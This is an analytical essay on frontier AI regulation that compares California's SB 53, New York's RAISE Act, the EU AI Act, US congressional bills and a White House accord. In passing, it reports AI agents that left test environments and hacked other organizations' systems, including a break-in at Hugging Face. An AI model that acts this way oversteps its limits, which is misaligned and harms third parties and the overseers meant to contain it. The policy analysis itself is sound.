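SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects its model weights and decides whether to deploy. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and describe the role of outside evaluators. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, by means such as a biological weapon or a model that escapes control.

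California's law requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, but sets no threshold of its own. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but only while the promise remains in the framework. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small. A company that loses $50 million for each week of delay, as in the earlier example, loses $1 million in less than three and a half hours.

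A law of this kind gives companies a reason to promise little. A prosecutor can prove that a company broke a rule requiring two weeks of outside testing, but would struggle to prove that its safeguards were not "appropriate". In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53. The company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its Preparedness Framework seemed to require. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. If a company can answer a complaint by explaining what it meant, the law constrains it only weakly. Still, when OpenAI broke earlier promises, its critics had no law to appeal to.

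New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. As passed, it would have set a release gate by law, forbidding a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. New York will hold developers to their published frameworks, as California does. It will require them to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and will set up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

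Illinois passed a third such law in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic had supported all three. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 it wasn't clear what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have added paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would let legislators learn what the dangers were before writing rules to address them. By June 2026 he thought it was time to write those rules. The argument for starting with disclosure was reasonable, but it depends on legislators passing targeted rules afterward, and CSIS found that the emerging consensus in state and international rules still focused on implementing and publishing safety frameworks.

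### How OpenAI turned its policy into a legal document

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28. It applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific duties under California's law and the EU's code. It covers the four risks named in the EU's code (cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control), along with security, incident response and the use of outside experts. The EU's code is probably why the new framework includes manipulation, a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework.

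OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices beyond what the law requires. The difference between the framework and the legal document affects which promises a government can enforce. For example, under the Preparedness Framework, a Critical rating in any of three categories halts development. One of these categories, AI self-improvement, is not among the four risks OpenAI listed for the legal document. Unless that document's section on loss of control contains an equivalent rule, California might be unable to act if OpenAI ignored the halt.

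Anthropic similarly kept its compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the framework in December 2025, two months before it rewrote the policy. Because the two documents were separate, Anthropic did not have to change the framework when it dropped its promise to pause.

Keeping research goals out of the legal document makes sense for the same reason that missing one shouldn't block a release. Release conditions are different, because a company can always meet them by delaying the release. A regulator could ask each developer to list the release conditions in its voluntary policy and mark which are also in its legal one. Customers and legislators would then know which conditions the company could waive without breaking the law.

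### Europe's duty to reduce the risk

The EU AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must assess and mitigate the systemic risks of these models, run tests that include adversarial attacks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

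A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in detail how developers can comply with the Act. Developers that follow it can use it to show compliance, and others must show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. A signatory writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers, decides which tiers are acceptable, and allows a margin for error. It may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

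This is a legally enforceable if-then commitment. The developer still writes its own tiers, as in California, but the Commission doesn't have to accept its conclusion. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a four-week delay would cost a company $200 million, the maximum fine would exceed that cost once the company's annual revenue passed about $6.7 billion. The European penalty is therefore large enough to change a release decision, unlike California's.

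Europe does not require approval, however. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale, or send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore still be reading the report when millions of people are using the model. They could then restrict a model that the company hosts, but a recall would do little about published weights.

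How far the law applies before a model's release is in dispute. By mid-October 2026, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

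The lawyers have a serious argument, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and the companies did not intend their agents to attack anyone. But the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to mitigate risks that stem from "development" as well as from sale and use, a duty that would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. The argument for exemption would also be much weaker if the agents ran on a model that was already on sale.

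The exemption makes sense for a university laboratory, or for an experiment whose failures affect no one outside, but it fits badly when a failure damages other people's computers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic alone has reported four cases of Claude models reaching other organizations' systems from test environments. If the lawyers win, a developer could run a dangerous model for months without any European safety duty if it had not yet sold the model.

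### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Part of the difficulty was preemption, a federal law's power to override state ones. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could override the three state laws for frontier developers. Congress could thus have replaced the existing duties with weaker ones.

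The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. The first version, from July, required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and none of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws.

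Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards. That leaves room for the science to improve, but developers would have little idea in advance what might get a model blocked, and the regulator would have to argue each case for blocking a model from scratch.

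Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Formal approval would be better than informal approval, even for companies that dislike both, because a written standard and a right of appeal would let a developer challenge a refusal that had more to do with politics than safety. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organizations to evaluate models.

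The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The models would have to meet government standards. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which seems to fit the break-in at Hugging Face. Most unusually, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

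In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies argued that the government, not the companies, should set mandatory standards. The coalition also called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The SAFE AI draft would meet both requests. FRONTIER would not meet the coalition's minimum, because it sets no binding standards.

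SAFE AI's main weakness is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would apply from September 2028. If OpenAI kept replacing its flagship models as quickly as it replaced GPT-6 Astra, it would release seven more in the meantime. The emergency power would help less than it seems to during that time, because the secretary would not yet have the routine tests that could reveal an emergency.

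None of the three is close to becoming law. SAFE AI is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who said companies should "show they’ve done their homework" before wide use (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects a veto of anything they pass (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may be more willing to cooperate now that they have seen the results of inaction.

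### The White House accord and Amodei's principles

President Trump has preferred voluntary agreements. On September 29, 2026, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Mascellino describes four layers of control: the company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

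The accord covers training, which most release rules leave out, and its layers resemble the controls that banks have long used. But it contains no capability threshold and no condition that a model must meet before release. A company could launch a model the day after an audit found serious problems without violating the accord. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The White House's SI Force has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported.

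Amodei signed the accord but wants much more. In his June essay, he compared AI models to airplanes, which manufacturers can't sell until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies them. Under his proposal, models above a certain level of training compute would have to undergo outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block or reverse a deployment if the results showed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas. He limited the power to these areas and asked for protection against political favoritism, because a government that can block any model for any reason could punish a company it dislikes.

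Amodei's November essay extended the gate to steps before release. Stanton quotes his proposal that the government should be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases. Developers would have to assess the risk each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. The other principles are evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, and limits on how fast models can improve their successors and how fast the industry as a whole can progress. Anthropic's own delays are a voluntary version of these limits. Amodei also opposes letting compliance protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and adds that liability alone isn't enough.

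Critics doubt that Anthropic will lobby for all of this. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. The November principles are far stronger than the draft as Hashim describes it. Anthropic may have changed its position, or its chief executive may ask for more in public than its lobbyists ask for in private. The company could settle the question by endorsing one of the three bills. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

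In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the evaluators in particular. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks accept them only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expected evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator who does similar work in the same office for $80,000 will sooner or later apply for one.

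Karpf is right about the incentives, but wrong to conclude that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block deployment, and he wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Legislators could address the salary problem by paying evaluators from a levy on developers and barring them, for a year or two, from joining a company they had examined.

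### Rivals and the antitrust suit

A company loses less money by waiting at a legal gate because its competitors have to wait too. Suppose a company loses $50 million for each week it delays a release, and three quarters of that is business taken by rivals. If the law holds rivals to the same rule, the loss falls to $12.5 million a week, and four weeks of testing are worth their cost if they lower the chance of a $100 billion harm by at least 0.05 percentage points, instead of 0.2. The real saving would be smaller, because companies reach the gate at different times and a rival that passed it last month can go on selling. An American law also can't stop a Chinese company from releasing a model at home. To address this, Amodei proposes restricting China's access to chips and protecting American companies' weights and methods from theft.

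Companies could try to agree on a common gate without a law requiring one, but that might violate antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development, as Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

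The suit faces a difficulty because American antitrust law forbids agreements, and several executives can publicly hold the same opinion without having made one. Still, the subscribers have some reason to worry. An agreement among competitors to delay better products looks much like an agreement to restrict supply, and companies could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. The legal risk is greatest for the shared training limits OpenAI has proposed, and least for a gate that one company sets for itself. A government rule largely avoids the problem, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need its rivals' consent. Until such a rule exists, regulators could publish guidance on which safety talks are lawful. Most antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) favored guidance over a formal exemption.

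### What a legal gate leaves unsolved

The three bills would also, to different degrees, weaken the developer's power to judge its own model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on its own judgment, weeks before Britain's AI Security Institute reported the model's simulated attacks on outside targets. A regulator with MONITOR's power could have withheld approval until that test was finished.

However, a regulator's decisions can only be as good as its evidence. If it used the looser test from the earlier example, it would still approve 50 of every 100 dangerous models, and customers might trust those models more because the government had approved them. A law could at least improve testing by guaranteeing outside testers several weeks with the final model, instead of the few days that Apollo Research had with Astra, and access to versions that have not been trained to refuse requests.

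Internal use is harder to cover. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but they can keep using the model in the meantime. SAFE AI would require tests before internal deployment. But a law that requires more tests also has to regulate how companies run them, or it could lead to more accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face.

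Regulators may also be too slow, and the damage depends on what happens when they miss a deadline. Merger law in the United States offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead, but they can extend the wait by asking for more information. A similar rule for AI would give officials a fixed time to examine each new frontier model before its release, and would prevent a slow office from delaying a harmless model indefinitely. For models that a developer has rated Critical, or whose weights it plans to publish, legislators could instead prohibit release until the regulator approves it.
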